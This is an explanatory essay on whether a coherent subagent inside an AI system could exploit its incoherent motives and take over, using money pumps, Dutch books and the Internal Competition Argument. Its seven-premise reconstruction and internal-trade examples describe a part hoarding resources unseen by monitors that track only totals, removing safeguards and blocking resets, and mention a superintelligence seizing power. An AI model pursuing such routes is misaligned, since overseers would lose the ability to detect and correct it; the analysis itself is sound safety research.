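# Can a coherent part of an AI system exploit its incoherent motives and take over?

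## Preferences, coherence and parts of an agent

An AI system can have several motives at once, such as finishing a task, avoiding certain statements and pleasing the user, and these may not fit together. According to one argument about advanced AI, such a mixture is unstable if one motive is consistent and the others are not, because the consistent motive will trade with, steer or rewrite the others until it alone determines what the system does. Few authors have defended this argument under a name of its own. Most of the relevant work comes from economics, bargaining theory and the study of voting, and usually concerns people or firms.

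A *part*, sometimes called a "subagent" or "shard", is a component of an AI system that pushes the system's decisions in its own direction. A part is coherent if its choices fit one consistent utility function, and incoherent otherwise. Takeover is a lasting rise in one part's share of the system's decisions, up to the point where the other parts no longer affect them.

### Preferences and utility functions

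A preference is a comparison between options, as when someone prefers tea to coffee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify it with the disposition to choose. The economists' view leaves little room for a motive that never shows in behaviour, which the philosophers' view easily allows.

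A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent picks the option with the highest expected number, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. To find Bangkok's number, we offer the traveller a lottery ticket that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller finds the ticket exactly as good as Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

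The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the numbers would describe the same traveller. Two people's utilities therefore have no common unit. Both may give Cardiff the same number even though one would love to go there and the other merely finds it the least bad option. The same would be true of two parts of one AI system, so nobody could tell which part "wants something more" just by comparing their numbers.

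In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who likes tea and coffee exactly equally meets this requirement, but someone who cannot say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty does not. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then it finds tea at least as good as water. The other two axioms concern gambles. *Independence* requires that a preference between two prizes stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of some third prize. *Continuity* rules out, among other things, outcomes so bad that the agent would not accept any chance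 of them, however small, in exchange for a gain.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that violating it costs money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because each would have to be larger than the next in a circle. The diner has a mushroom slice, and a trader offers to replace it with pineapple for one cent. She pays. He then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and the onion with mushroom, both for free, and she accepts each time. She now has the slice she started with and one cent less, and the trader can begin again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s.

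The diner loses only if she would still pay something for the next swap, however many rounds she has already paid for, and treats each offer as if it were the last. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how she can avoid the loss if she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the end. If she took the onion slice, she would then swap it for mushroom. She likes pineapple better than mushroom minus the cent, so she will refuse the onion. She can therefore safely pay a cent for the pineapple, stop trading and eat a topping she prefers to the original one.

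Foresight does not protect her from every trader, though. In Gustafsson's improved version, moved to the pizzeria, the trader first demands one cent to go away. If she refuses, he will offer her onion for her mushroom slice, and if she refuses that, pineapple. She again reasons backwards. She would accept the pineapple, since she prefers it to mushroom. Refusing the onion would therefore leave her with pineapple, and she prefers onion to pineapple, so she would accept the onion. Refusing to pay would thus leave her with onion. She would rather have mushroom and be a cent poorer, so she pays to keep the slice she already had.

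A diner who could commit herself to declining every offer would keep both the slice and the cent. *Money Pump with Foresight* considers such "resolute" choice as an alternative to backward reasoning. Gustafsson rejects it and relies instead on the plausible assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects more generally that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms with a utility function but contains nothing about exploitation, while the money-pump arguments do concern exploitation but are not theorems.

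A weakness in someone's preferences does no harm by itself. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) points out that a merely hypothetical exploiter takes nothing; someone has to know about the weakness, want to use it and be able to offer the right trades. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the prospect of loss reforms the victim only if the victim can detect the flaw, has enough at stake to give it priority, is moved by the loss and can change its own preferences. Outside traders who meet Bales's conditions may be rare, but another part of the same system looks like a much better placed trader, which is part of the takeover argument's appeal.

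### Four kinds of incoherence

Motives can fail to fit a utility function in at least four ways, and they are not equally easy to exploit.

The diner's preferences form a *cycle*. Cyclic preferences need not be silly. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one to two, two to three, and three to one. Cycles are the most exploitable kind of incoherence, because at each step of a well-designed money pump the victim's own preferences require her to accept the offer.

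An agent has a *gap* between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. In Thornley's example, a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. A trader could try to profit by offering her the album for her egg, and then the egg back for the album and a dollar. She might accept both trades, but her preferences don't require her to accept either. If she accepts only the first, the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

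Thornley adds that an agent with gaps in her preferences can protect herself from money pumps by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. This policy never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Bales suspects that the money pump against gaps still works when the aim is only to predict how an AI system will behave, but he does not argue for this. Until someone does, gaps look far less exploitable than cycles. A separate dispute is whether gaps would last inside a system whose parts can make contracts, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that they would not.

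Exchange rates that change with context are perhaps the most familiar failing. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a similar example with fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange, trades the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three, so she ends with one orange and only five apples, a loss of three apples however much she values oranges.

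Not every shifting rate is a mistake. Grace notes that a buyer who really does value red balls more on Tuesdays is under no internal pressure to change. *Why Subagents?* considers a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, and the reverse when arriving from Philadelphia. If the route matters to the traveller, "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" are different outcomes, and the preferences are consistent. Whether the agent can be exploited here depends on whether it cares about the context or is only influenced by it.

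*Rules about acts* concern what the agent itself does, not how the world turns out. Take a doctor who will not lie to a patient, even if one lie today would prevent five lies by colleagues tomorrow. A scale that ranks outcomes by the number of lies told would recommend the lie. She refuses any deal that includes lying, whatever a trader offers, so a money pump that needs such a deal fails. But she loses the good results that lying would have brought. Such rules can be very strong. In a 2000 study of "taboo trade-offs", most subjects grew angry at a hospital administrator merely for considering whether to spend $1,000,000 on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. Yet a hospital that refuses to compare such options may save fewer people with the same money, for example if a $10,000 hygiene course would save a hundred lives.

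A utility function can represent the doctor's rule if we add "and she told no lie" to the description of each outcome. But the same method can fit a utility function to any behaviour. Grace, taking up a point of Rohin Shah's, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So saying that something "fits no utility function" is meaningful only if we limit what counts as an outcome. For the takeover argument, the natural limit is how the world turns out. A preference about how the world turns out is a *consequentialist preference*, and by this standard the doctor's rule is incoherent, however admirable it is.

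### Parts as description and parts as mechanism

A group can have incoherent preferences even when each of its members has coherent ones. Bales describes a board of three directors, each with consistent preferences, who decide by majority. Two directors prefer plan X to Y, a different two prefer Y to Z, and yet another two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle. An observer who sees an AI system choose in circles therefore cannot conclude that any of its parts is incoherent, and may be wrong to assume that it has parts at all.

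The claim that an agent has parts may be purely descriptive, meaning that the agent behaves as if it contained several choosers. *Why Subagents?* gives the standard example of an eater who will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings fits this behavior, but a committee does if one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and each has a veto. With finitely many options, such a committee can reproduce any pattern of preferences that has no cycles. This result concerns only how preferences can be represented, so the same eater might have a single decision process and never have thought about how the toppings compare.

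Descriptive claims about utility have the same limit. Suppose the hospital administrator funds everything that costs under $500,000 per life saved and nothing that costs over $600,000. He behaves as if he priced a life at $510,000, or equally at $590,000, but he may have no such figure in mind. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies a similar test to AI models. A model's choices from a series of budgets fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy a consistency condition that economists devised for consumers. Passing the test shows that the choices are consistent, but not what produced them.

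The *mechanistic* claim is stronger: the system really contains separable processes, each with its own aim, which someone could in principle find, measure and perhaps remove. *Why Subagents?* moves from the weaker claim to this one near its end, where it bets that a full scan of a human brain would show something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to a single one. The bet may be right, but the committee result gives it little support, because that result would hold whether or not the bet is right.

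Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there. The other is quarrelling because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car leave for the wrong place. The cars look the same from the street, but the contented couple will probably stay, while the quarrelling couple will, with luck, reach an agreement and drive off. A model fitted only to what the cars have done so far would make the same prediction for both and be wrong about one of them.

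The takeover argument requires real parts, as in the example of the quarrelling car. If parts are only a convenient way to describe behaviour, "one part has gained control" means only that a simpler description now fits the behaviour, and no part has caused the change. For one part to exploit another, as in a money pump between parts, both must exist as mechanisms and the loser must have something to lose. The partners in Grace's couples meet these conditions because they are people, but the parts of a trained network might not. Grace grants that it is not entirely clear when an inner process should be called a preference, and suggests checking whether it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A coherent part would pass that test almost by definition. Many of the parts it supposedly exploits might well fail, such as a rule that fires in only one kind of situation.

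## The argument that a coherent part takes over

Steven Byrnes gives the clearest published statement of the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), though he thinks it is probably wrong. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that would learn as brains do. He explains in the essay why he is somewhat less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. One reason is that Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI could keep motives of more than one kind.

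### The Internal Competition Argument

Byrnes uses "consequentialist preferences" more narrowly than most people, to mean preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is finished, and especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished. Such preferences are also dangerous, since power and resources help with almost any long-term goal. But he doubts that a superintelligence would have only consequentialist preferences.

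Byrnes considers three reasons why someone might expect a purely consequentialist AI. One is the *External Competition Argument*, which says that pure consequentialists will outcompete all other AIs. Byrnes answers that an AI only has to be consequentialist enough to stop rivals from appearing. He is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could do this, even though von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist. Another reason is the *Training Argument*, which says that training selects for high reward, and that the model with the highest reward would be one that pursues only reward. Byrnes finds this worrying for the systems he expects, though he thinks a different sort of reward function could solve the problem.

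According to the *Internal Competition Argument*, as a single AI reflects on its own motives, "the consequentialist preferences will squash the non-consequentialist preferences". Byrnes thinks this is "probably wrong, or at least overstated", though he has some uncertainty, and says he hasn't seen a really compelling version of the argument.

Byrnes answers two versions of the argument that he considers bad. Some people speak of "optimization pressure" as an outside force that wears down every other motive. Byrnes objects that the pressure has to come from the AI itself, which will optimise what it wants to optimise, by methods it wants to use. Others picture non-consequentialist preferences as rules that the AI obeys grudgingly while it searches for loopholes. Byrnes replies that a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all her intelligence and creativity into being one.

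A commenter on the post defended the talk of loopholes, arguing that an agent that wants to keep a rule and also wants other things will look for ways to get all of them. These may include ways no one had in mind when the rule was made, which the agent would see as clever solutions. That seems right, but it shows only that a rule may restrict an agent less than its designers hoped. The doctor who will not lie may become very good at misleading people with true statements, but her rule still excludes every lie. The rule would lose all its influence only if the loopholes kept growing. The commenter also restated the argument in terms of successors, since an AI that refuses to kill might build another AI that does not refuse.

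The same commenter complained that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who may never have claimed that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes. Byrnes then added a note to his post changing the question from why Yudkowsky expects pure consequentialism to why someone might, so the Internal Competition Argument has no declared defender.

Byrnes's version also covers less than the title "coherent part takes over" suggests. Wanting to be a good friend is incoherent only in the sense that the doctor's rule is, not because the motive is confused, and such rules are hard to exploit by trade. If consequentialist preferences do suppress the others, they probably do it by some means other than trade.

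### A seed of coherence

A version of the argument that explicitly refers to parts appeared in *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a user called DragonGod. In this sense, an agent is strongly coherent if it always picks roughly the action with the highest expected value according to one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argued that learning gives agents habits of thought that worked in the past, each most active in situations like those where it worked, and that this does not make the agents strongly coherent. DragonGod also argued that such an agent would not choose to become strongly coherent, because the change would destroy most of what it values, and would "most emphatically" refuse a pill with that effect.

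One reader answered by imagining the agent's mind as a collection of parts. By chance or design, some of them cooperate, meaning that their actions bring about a result in a fairly stable way. The others work against each other or have no purpose. If the cooperating parts have a reachable goal, they will move toward it much more efficiently than the other parts obstruct them. The reader concluded that "once there's some seed of coherence, it can win" over the rest.

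This short version of the takeover argument doesn't explain how a coherent part would turn its successes into more influence. Suppose an assistant has ten parts with one vote each. Three want short answers, and the other seven pull in different directions and mostly cancel out. The three will often get short answers, but afterward they will still have three votes out of ten. They can win over the rest only if their successes bring them more votes.

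The reply to this answer was a different objection. If motives are contextual, as DragonGod had proposed, a part has no fixed weight. A group of parts might settle nearly every decision about code but have almost no effect on a conversation with a grieving user. No single utility function would then describe the agent, even counting only the parts that cooperate. According to the reply, it is also highly unrealistic that a group of values would steadily pursue one fixed, non-trivial goal.

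Contextual weights are a serious obstacle to a coherent part taking over, though perhaps not a permanent one. A part that dominates in one context could use its influence there to make that context more common, or to change the system so that it dominates in other contexts too. If it can do neither, the reply succeeds, and the part dominates only in that context.

The two also argued about hypothetical pills that change a person's motives. The one who wrote the reply would refuse a pill meant only to raise or lower coherence, but would gladly take pills that edited particular values, such as an urge that interfered with more important aims. The first reader then asked how many of the value-editing pills a person would choose to take increase coherence, and how many reduce it. If most increase it, a long series of individually sensible edits could make the person coherent even though she never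 wanted coherence for its own sake.

This is the best argument in the exchange, but it does not show that a coherent part would take over. The person who takes the pills consults all her values, including the ones she trims. The first reader explains human coherence in a similar way, saying that people have a conscious "outer loop" that gives them more power over their separate urges than other animals have over theirs. Such a loop could make a mind more coherent without any one urge taking control.

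The first reader suggested, as evidence for a trend, that humans are more coherent than other animals. Another participant pointed to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 survey in which experts rated animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. The more intelligent an entity seemed, the less coherent they judged it to be, with a single ant near the coherent end of the scale and humans near the other. The first reader doubted that "coherence" meant the same thing in each case. The survey proposed measuring it in machines by how well a system copes with changed surroundings, and in animals by how much of their effort goes into survival. Humans would do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second. The ratings are evidence against the assumption that more intelligence means more coherence. They provide little evidence about takeover, because an ant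 could be coherent from the start without any part of it having defeated another.

### Moving competition inside the agent

Coherence arguments do not change an agent's preferences by themselves, but Grace lists three ways they might matter in practice. An agent may notice that its preferences are making it worse off and reform them. The people or processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones. Coherent agents may also have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

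Two of Byrnes's arguments each fit one possibility on this list. The Training Argument is about the processes that produce an AI, and the External Competition Argument is about competition between AIs. The Internal Competition Argument mixes the remaining possibilities, because "reflection" suggests an agent reforming itself and "squash" suggests a contest that one side wins.

Reform and takeover lead to different results. Grace expects a reformed agent to look much like its old self, only less conflicted. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. If one motive had been pulling the price up and another down, twelve would be a compromise that both still influenced. After a takeover, the winning motive alone would determine the price.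 An agent can therefore become fully coherent without any part taking control, so evidence that incoherence is wasteful does not favour takeover over compromise.

Grace's illustration of waste has the same limit. Two people want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat, so they cover less distance in either direction than one driver would. They have good reason to stop swapping, but the example doesn't show who should drive, and they might agree to visit one place today and the other tomorrow.

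The takeover argument requires competition between parts of one agent, rather than reform. Grace discusses mainly self-reform. She expects the other two routes to be similar but says that she has not thought them through, and the competition she has in mind is between whole agents. When firms compete, customers move to the better firm, and the worse one may go bankrupt. Inside an AI system, it is unclear what a part could lose or whether it could be eliminated. A habit of refusing certain requests might be overruled repeatedly and remain just as strong, if nothing has changed the network that produces it. The internal version does have one advantage over the market version, because a part cannot move to another mind the way a badly treated customer can move to another firm.

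Even for whole agents, Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution and culture that long. She also doubts that, by its own standards, a truly incoherent creature should always want to become coherent. An agent may have an incentive to become coherent without ever becoming so.

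### The argument in seven premises

Neither Byrnes nor the LessWrong answer explains how being more efficient leads to having more control. Ideas from economics that neither mentions, such as prices and money pumps, can supply that step. The reconstruction below combines the proponents' claim with those ideas, and none of the people quoted so far defends it as a whole.

Suppose an AI research assistant has two parts. One has the goal of getting experiments finished. The other handles presentation, and it prefers tables to charts, charts to prose, and prose to tables. Each part has an allowance of computing time and can give some of it to the other. The experiment part can take over by trading only if seven conditions hold.

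1. The system contains separable parts. Both parts must be real mechanisms. Research on the inner workings of language models tests this, and in AI systems that engineers deliberately build from competing components it is true by design.
2. The parts can gain or lose something. Here it is computing time, but any internal currency would do, such as memory, priority or voting weight. Systems with an explicit internal market are the easiest place to check.
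3. The incoherent part accepts bad offers. The presentation part must keep paying a second of computing time to exchange prose for charts, charts for tables, and tables for prose again. An analysis of trade and arbitrage between parts shows which kinds of incoherence have this effect.
4. The incoherent part neither learns from its losses nor has any protection against them. Vetoes, binding contracts and fair bargaining rules are the obvious protections. Self-modification tests them from the other direction, since the coherent part might be able to remove them.
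5. Gains accumulate. A thousand rounds of trading must leave the experiment part about a thousand seconds better off. If each part gets a fresh allowance every morning, yesterday's profit is worthless. Models of how small advantages grow or fade over time test this.
6. Gains buy control. More computing time must give the experiment part more say over what the assistant does, including in matters of presentation. Control over attention and over the order of choices would be an especially direct form of such influence.
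7. Nothing outside resets the balance. Further training, an engineer or a plain restart could undo the gains. Whether the winner can prevent this depends on how far it can modify the system or shape its successors.

Even if all seven are true, it follows only that the experiment part's share of control grows while the trading continues. That share might stop at 80%. For example, the presentation part could have one firm rule, such as never inventing data, that it will not trade away for any amount of computing time. Its influence would then shrink to that rule and stay there. A full takeover also requires that the weaker part is willing to trade away everything it controls, or that the stronger part can take it without a trade.

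If each of the seven premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven are true would be only about 21%. But the premises are not independent. For example, a system with an internal currency almost certainly has parts that hold it. The true probability could therefore be much higher.

The list also describes only one way of taking over, in which the other parts accept bad offers. A part could instead steer attention, which requires access to whatever decides what the system considers, or rewrite its rivals, which requires access to the machinery that produces the other motives. Showing that parts never trade would not refute these versions of the argument. They still assume that the system has separable parts, that changes last and that nothing outside the system corrects them, so the argument would be weakened most if one of these premises were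 false.

### Consistency, foresight and caring about outcomes

The phrase "coherent part" tends to conflate three properties that a part would need to take over. Its choices must be consistent with one another, it must plan ahead, and it must care how the world turns out, since otherwise it has no use for control. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* likewise treats internal coherence and consequentialist planning as separate concepts, and *Decomposing agency* questions the assumption that "AI agents" form a natural class.

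Consistency alone would not lead a part to exploit the others. Grace mentions in passing a kind of creature that always picks the option labelled "A". The choices of a part like this would never contradict one another, but it would want nothing from the world and so have no reason to exploit another part. It would also be easy to exploit, because any part that could write the labels could control its choices. Requiring a utility function over states of the world excludes this case, but it does not add foresight. A part that always buys the cheapest printer has a consistent aim but does not consider the price of ink. Such a part could not set up a series of trades in which the profit comes only at the end.

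The diner who reasons backwards and still pays a trader to go away has foresight but is inconsistent. The gym-buying assistant cares about its user's membership and money, but it weighs them inconsistently and judges each offer without considering later ones.

Planning can also be confined to one subject. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue about whether a highly capable AI must pursue the same goal everywhere, includes the example of a system that chooses chess moves by looking ahead but tells jokes by repeating ones it has heard, whatever their effect. The participant who gives this example also distinguishes what a system knows from what it uses in planning. An AI that does machine-learning research might understand how to seize extra processors without ever considering doing so to finish a project. Similarly, a planning part might know another part's weaknesses without planning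 to exploit them.

The other participant finds this unlikely for an AI that can do original research. Such work constantly requires noticing a gap in one's knowledge, filling it and planning with the result. The AI would have practised this in thousands of settings during training, so it would be strange if it failed to do it for just one topic. This is a good reason to expect wide-ranging planning in very capable systems, but not to think that the system's other parts have anything the part that plans can take.

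It is also easy to mistake skill for coherence. The dialogue compares two chess programs that both search through possible moves. One evaluates positions with excellent learned estimates, and the other uses a few crude rules. The first plays better and so seems more single-minded about winning, although both plan in the same way. Similarly, someone who sees an AI system become more effective could conclude that one part is gaining control when the system has only become better at everything it was already doing.

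There is also more than one way to care about outcomes. In the comments on his post, Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that wants him to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible for itself and hand it over later. A superintelligence that wanted him to keep power continuously could not do this, and would presumably let him correct it. Byrnes regards the second preference as not really consequentialist, because it is not just about the distant future. His critic would still call it consequentialist, because consequences mainly determine the action. Under Byrnes's definition, this preference is therefore among the motives that are supposed to lose in the Internal Competition Argument, though under his critic's definition it could be the one that takes over.

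## Trades and arbitrage between parts

Trade is the easiest to check of the ways a coherent part might take over, because we can write down who gives what to whom. The usual examples involve an outside trader, and the internal trades below are reconstructions that make this trader a part of the AI system.

### A money pump with both sides inside

Suppose an AI system has two parts, each with 100 computing credits. The incoherent part prefers running task X to task Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and it will pay one credit for any swap to a task it prefers. The coherent part controls the slots in which tasks run. It doesn't care which task is running, but it wants more credits. The system starts by running X. The coherent part offers to replace X with Z, then Z with Y, and then Y with X, at one credit per swap.

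| | Task running | Incoherent part | Coherent part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After one swap | Z | 99 | 101 | 200 |
| After two swaps | Y | 98 | 102 | 200 |
| After one full cycle | X | 97 | 103 | 200 |
| After ten cycles | X | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| After 33 cycles | X | 1 | 199 | 200 |

One more swap takes the incoherent part's last credit.

The internal pump moves credits between parts of the system but leaves the total at 200, so someone who monitors only the total will see nothing wrong. With an external pump, the money leaves, as it does when the diner pays a trader in the pizzeria. If an outside trader ran this pump for ten cycles, the system would have only 170 credits left and could do less work. The usual reason to expect incoherence to disappear is that it makes an agent poorer than its rivals or less useful to its designers. An internal pump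 need not do either, so it could run for longer than an external one.

The system as a whole does lose credits if swapping tasks wastes work. Suppose each swap uses up a fifth of a credit to unload one task and load another. Ten cycles then waste 6 credits while moving 30 from one part to the other. Designers looking for waste would find a 3% loss, and might not guess that one part had lost 30% of its credits to the other.

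While the pump runs, the incoherent part gets its way on every task. This suits a coherent part that wants only credits. A coherent part that wanted X to run would earn three credits per cycle but would have to let Z and Y run too. It might prefer to keep X and forgo the credits. Earning credits also doesn't by itself give the coherent part control.

The ledger alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the part that pays may be getting something it wants. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who pays to go back and forth between two cities and may simply enjoy the journeys. A part that pays three credits per cycle for Z, then Y, then X may likewise want the tasks to rotate. One could test this by offering it a choice between a full rotation for three credits and X throughout for free. If it chooses the rotation, nobody is cheating it, although the coherent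 part still ends up with 130 credits after ten cycles.

The coherent part might also profit because it knows more. Suppose it knows that the system is about to cancel task Y, and sells the other part a swap to Y anyway. This would work on a perfectly coherent buyer too. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, therefore requires that the exploiter in a money pump know nothing the victim does not know. The parts of a real system may not meet that requirement. If one part wins most of its trades, better information could explain the success that the takeover argument attributes to coherence.

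### Buying low and selling high

A part with no cycle in its preferences may still trade at inconsistent rates. For example, it might sell a unit of memory for 2 credits while the system is writing code, and buy one for 3 credits while the system is talking to a user. A trader that buys from it in the first context and sells back in the second gains one credit per round. The part ends each round with the same memory and one credit less, so if it starts with 100 credits, it runs out after 100 rounds.

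The victim makes this mistake because it considers only the present context. If it looked ahead to the next conversation, it would not sell for 2 credits what it will soon want back for 3. The trader has to wait for the context to change. If the system moves from code to conversation four times a day, the trader makes at most four credits a day on each unit, unless it can cause the changes itself. Nobody could profit if the prices were reversed and the part bought at 2 and sold at 3. That spread would protect the part much as a gap in preferences does.

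A part with inconsistent beliefs can lose credits in a similar way. Suppose it thinks a job has a 40% chance of finishing today and a 40% chance of finishing tomorrow, but only a 60% chance of finishing on one of the two days. For a bet that pays 10 credits, it considers 4 credits a fair price on each single day and 6 credits a fair price on "either day". A trader sells it both single-day bets for 8 credits in total and buys the "either day" bet from it for 6. If the job finishes on one of the days, the part wins 10 credits on one bet and pays out 10 on another. If the job doesn't finish on either day, no one pays out anything. Either way, the part loses 2 credits. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and economists often use the same name for money pumps.

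Two parts can also have different exchange rates without either being inconsistent. Suppose a planning part always values a unit of memory at 2 credits, and a search part always values it at 3. If the planning part sells a unit to the search part for 2.5 credits, each gains half a credit by its own valuation. A third part could act as a middleman, buying at 2.1 and selling at 2.9, but it would earn its profit of 0.8 credits per unit only until the other two traded directly.

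Profits of this kind usually shrink even if the middleman keeps trading. As the planning part runs short of memory, it will value each remaining unit more, and the search part will value each additional unit less, until their rates meet and they have no reason to trade. The part with inconsistent rates has no such stopping point, so a trader can keep taking its credits just as easily until none are left.

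A part that is gaining resources may be exploiting another part, or it may be moving memory to where it is most useful. A middleman that keeps gaining can probably stop the other parts from trading directly, for example by controlling the channel they use to exchange messages. That advantage comes from its position, so a less coherent part in the same position could have it too.

### The winter coat

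A part's exchange rates may also change simply because time passes. The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives an example in his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*. It involves two people who discount the future differently, meaning that they count a later reward as worth less than an immediate one, but not by the same rule. For an exponential discounter, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every month of delay. A hyperbolic discounter instead follows the formula

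V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what a reward is worth now, A is what it will be worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. A delay from now until next month then reduces the value a lot, while a further month added to a long delay hardly matters.

Ainslie asks audiences to choose between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 in three years. According to Scott-Kakures, in a review of *Breakdown of Will*, more than half usually want the $100. But when the choice is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, almost everyone picks the $200. The formula gives this result if k is 1 per year, because $200 in three years is then worth $50 now, less than the immediate $100. Adding six years to both delays makes the $100 worth about $14 and the $200 worth $20. An exponential discounter would never switch, because the three extra years always reduce the value by the same proportion.

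In Ainslie's example, an exponential discounter buys a hyperbolic discounter's winter coat every spring and sells it back to him every autumn, when he values it more because winter is near. Suppose the coat will be worth $180 to him in winter, and his discount rate k is 1 per month. In spring, eight months before winter, he values it at $180/9 = $20. In autumn, one month before winter, he values it at $180/2 = $90. The trader can buy it for $21 and sell it back for $89, so the owner loses $68 each year.

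In spring, the owner values the $89 he will pay in seven months at only $89/8, or about $11, so he gladly takes the $21 even if he foresees that he will buy the coat back. He is effectively taking out a very expensive loan, which a sufficiently impatient exponential discounter might also accept. He is inconsistent because he would have rejected the same loan a year earlier, when he would have valued the $21 at $1.62 and the $89 at $4.45.

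Ainslie thinks that people defend themselves against such temptations by treating one choice as a precedent for all similar ones. This would protect the coat's owner. If he believes that selling it this spring means selling it every spring for ten years, he gains about $10 from this year's trade but counts a slightly larger loss from the other nine. He therefore keeps the coat, even though he discounts the future in the same way as before.

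Harrison and Lau dispute the evidence that people discount hyperbolically. They argue that subjects in badly controlled experiments may doubt that the later payment will arrive, and that with proper controls and real money people behave like exponential discounters. This dispute matters less for parts of an AI system, which could discount either way regardless of what people do. A part that gives away memory in the morning and trades away a lot to get it back just before an evening deadline would be in the same position as the owner of the coat.

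### Refusing the whole series

The diner who foresaw the offers could pay for one swap and then stop. If a refusal ended the offers, the incoherent part could likewise pay one credit for Z and refuse to go further. But a trader inside the same system has no reason to leave. Rabinowicz considers a persistent exploiter, who repeats the offer after every refusal.

Suppose the part starts with X and 100 credits and knows there are three rounds. Accepting one offer in total leaves it with Z and 99 credits, accepting two leaves it with Y and 98, and accepting three leaves it with X and 97. The payments are too small to change which task it prefers. It reasons backwards as follows.

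- In the last round it will accept, whatever it has done before, because the swap always brings a task it prefers.
- In the second round, if it has already bought Z, accepting leads to X and refusing leads to Y. It prefers X, so it will accept. If it has bought nothing yet, accepting leads to Y and refusing leads to Z. It prefers Y, so again it will accept.
- In the first round, it knows that it will accept both later offers. Accepting now therefore leads to X with 97 credits, and refusing leads to Y with 98. It prefers X, so it accepts.

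The part paid three credits for the task it already had, even though it foresaw everything. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with longer cycles and more rounds, as long as the payments stay small enough. *Money Pumps* (2022) describes a character called George, whose habit of reasoning backwards protects him from an ordinary pump but lets Rabinowicz's pump ruin him.

Like the resolute diner, the part would avoid exploitation if it made a single decision to refuse the offers in all three rounds. Rabinowicz concludes that a competent agent who wants to be better off can be exploited in this way only if it is "disunified", meaning that it decides separately on matters it could decide together. Consistent preferences are therefore a more important safeguard for a disunified mind than for one that decides everything together.

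The part's preferences remain cyclic even if it considers all three tasks together. It might choose X from the three but Z if only X and Z were available. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent still finds some option worth choosing when all of them are available. To exploit a benign cycle, a coherent part must therefore offer the tasks in pairs, which already requires some control over how choices reach the other part.

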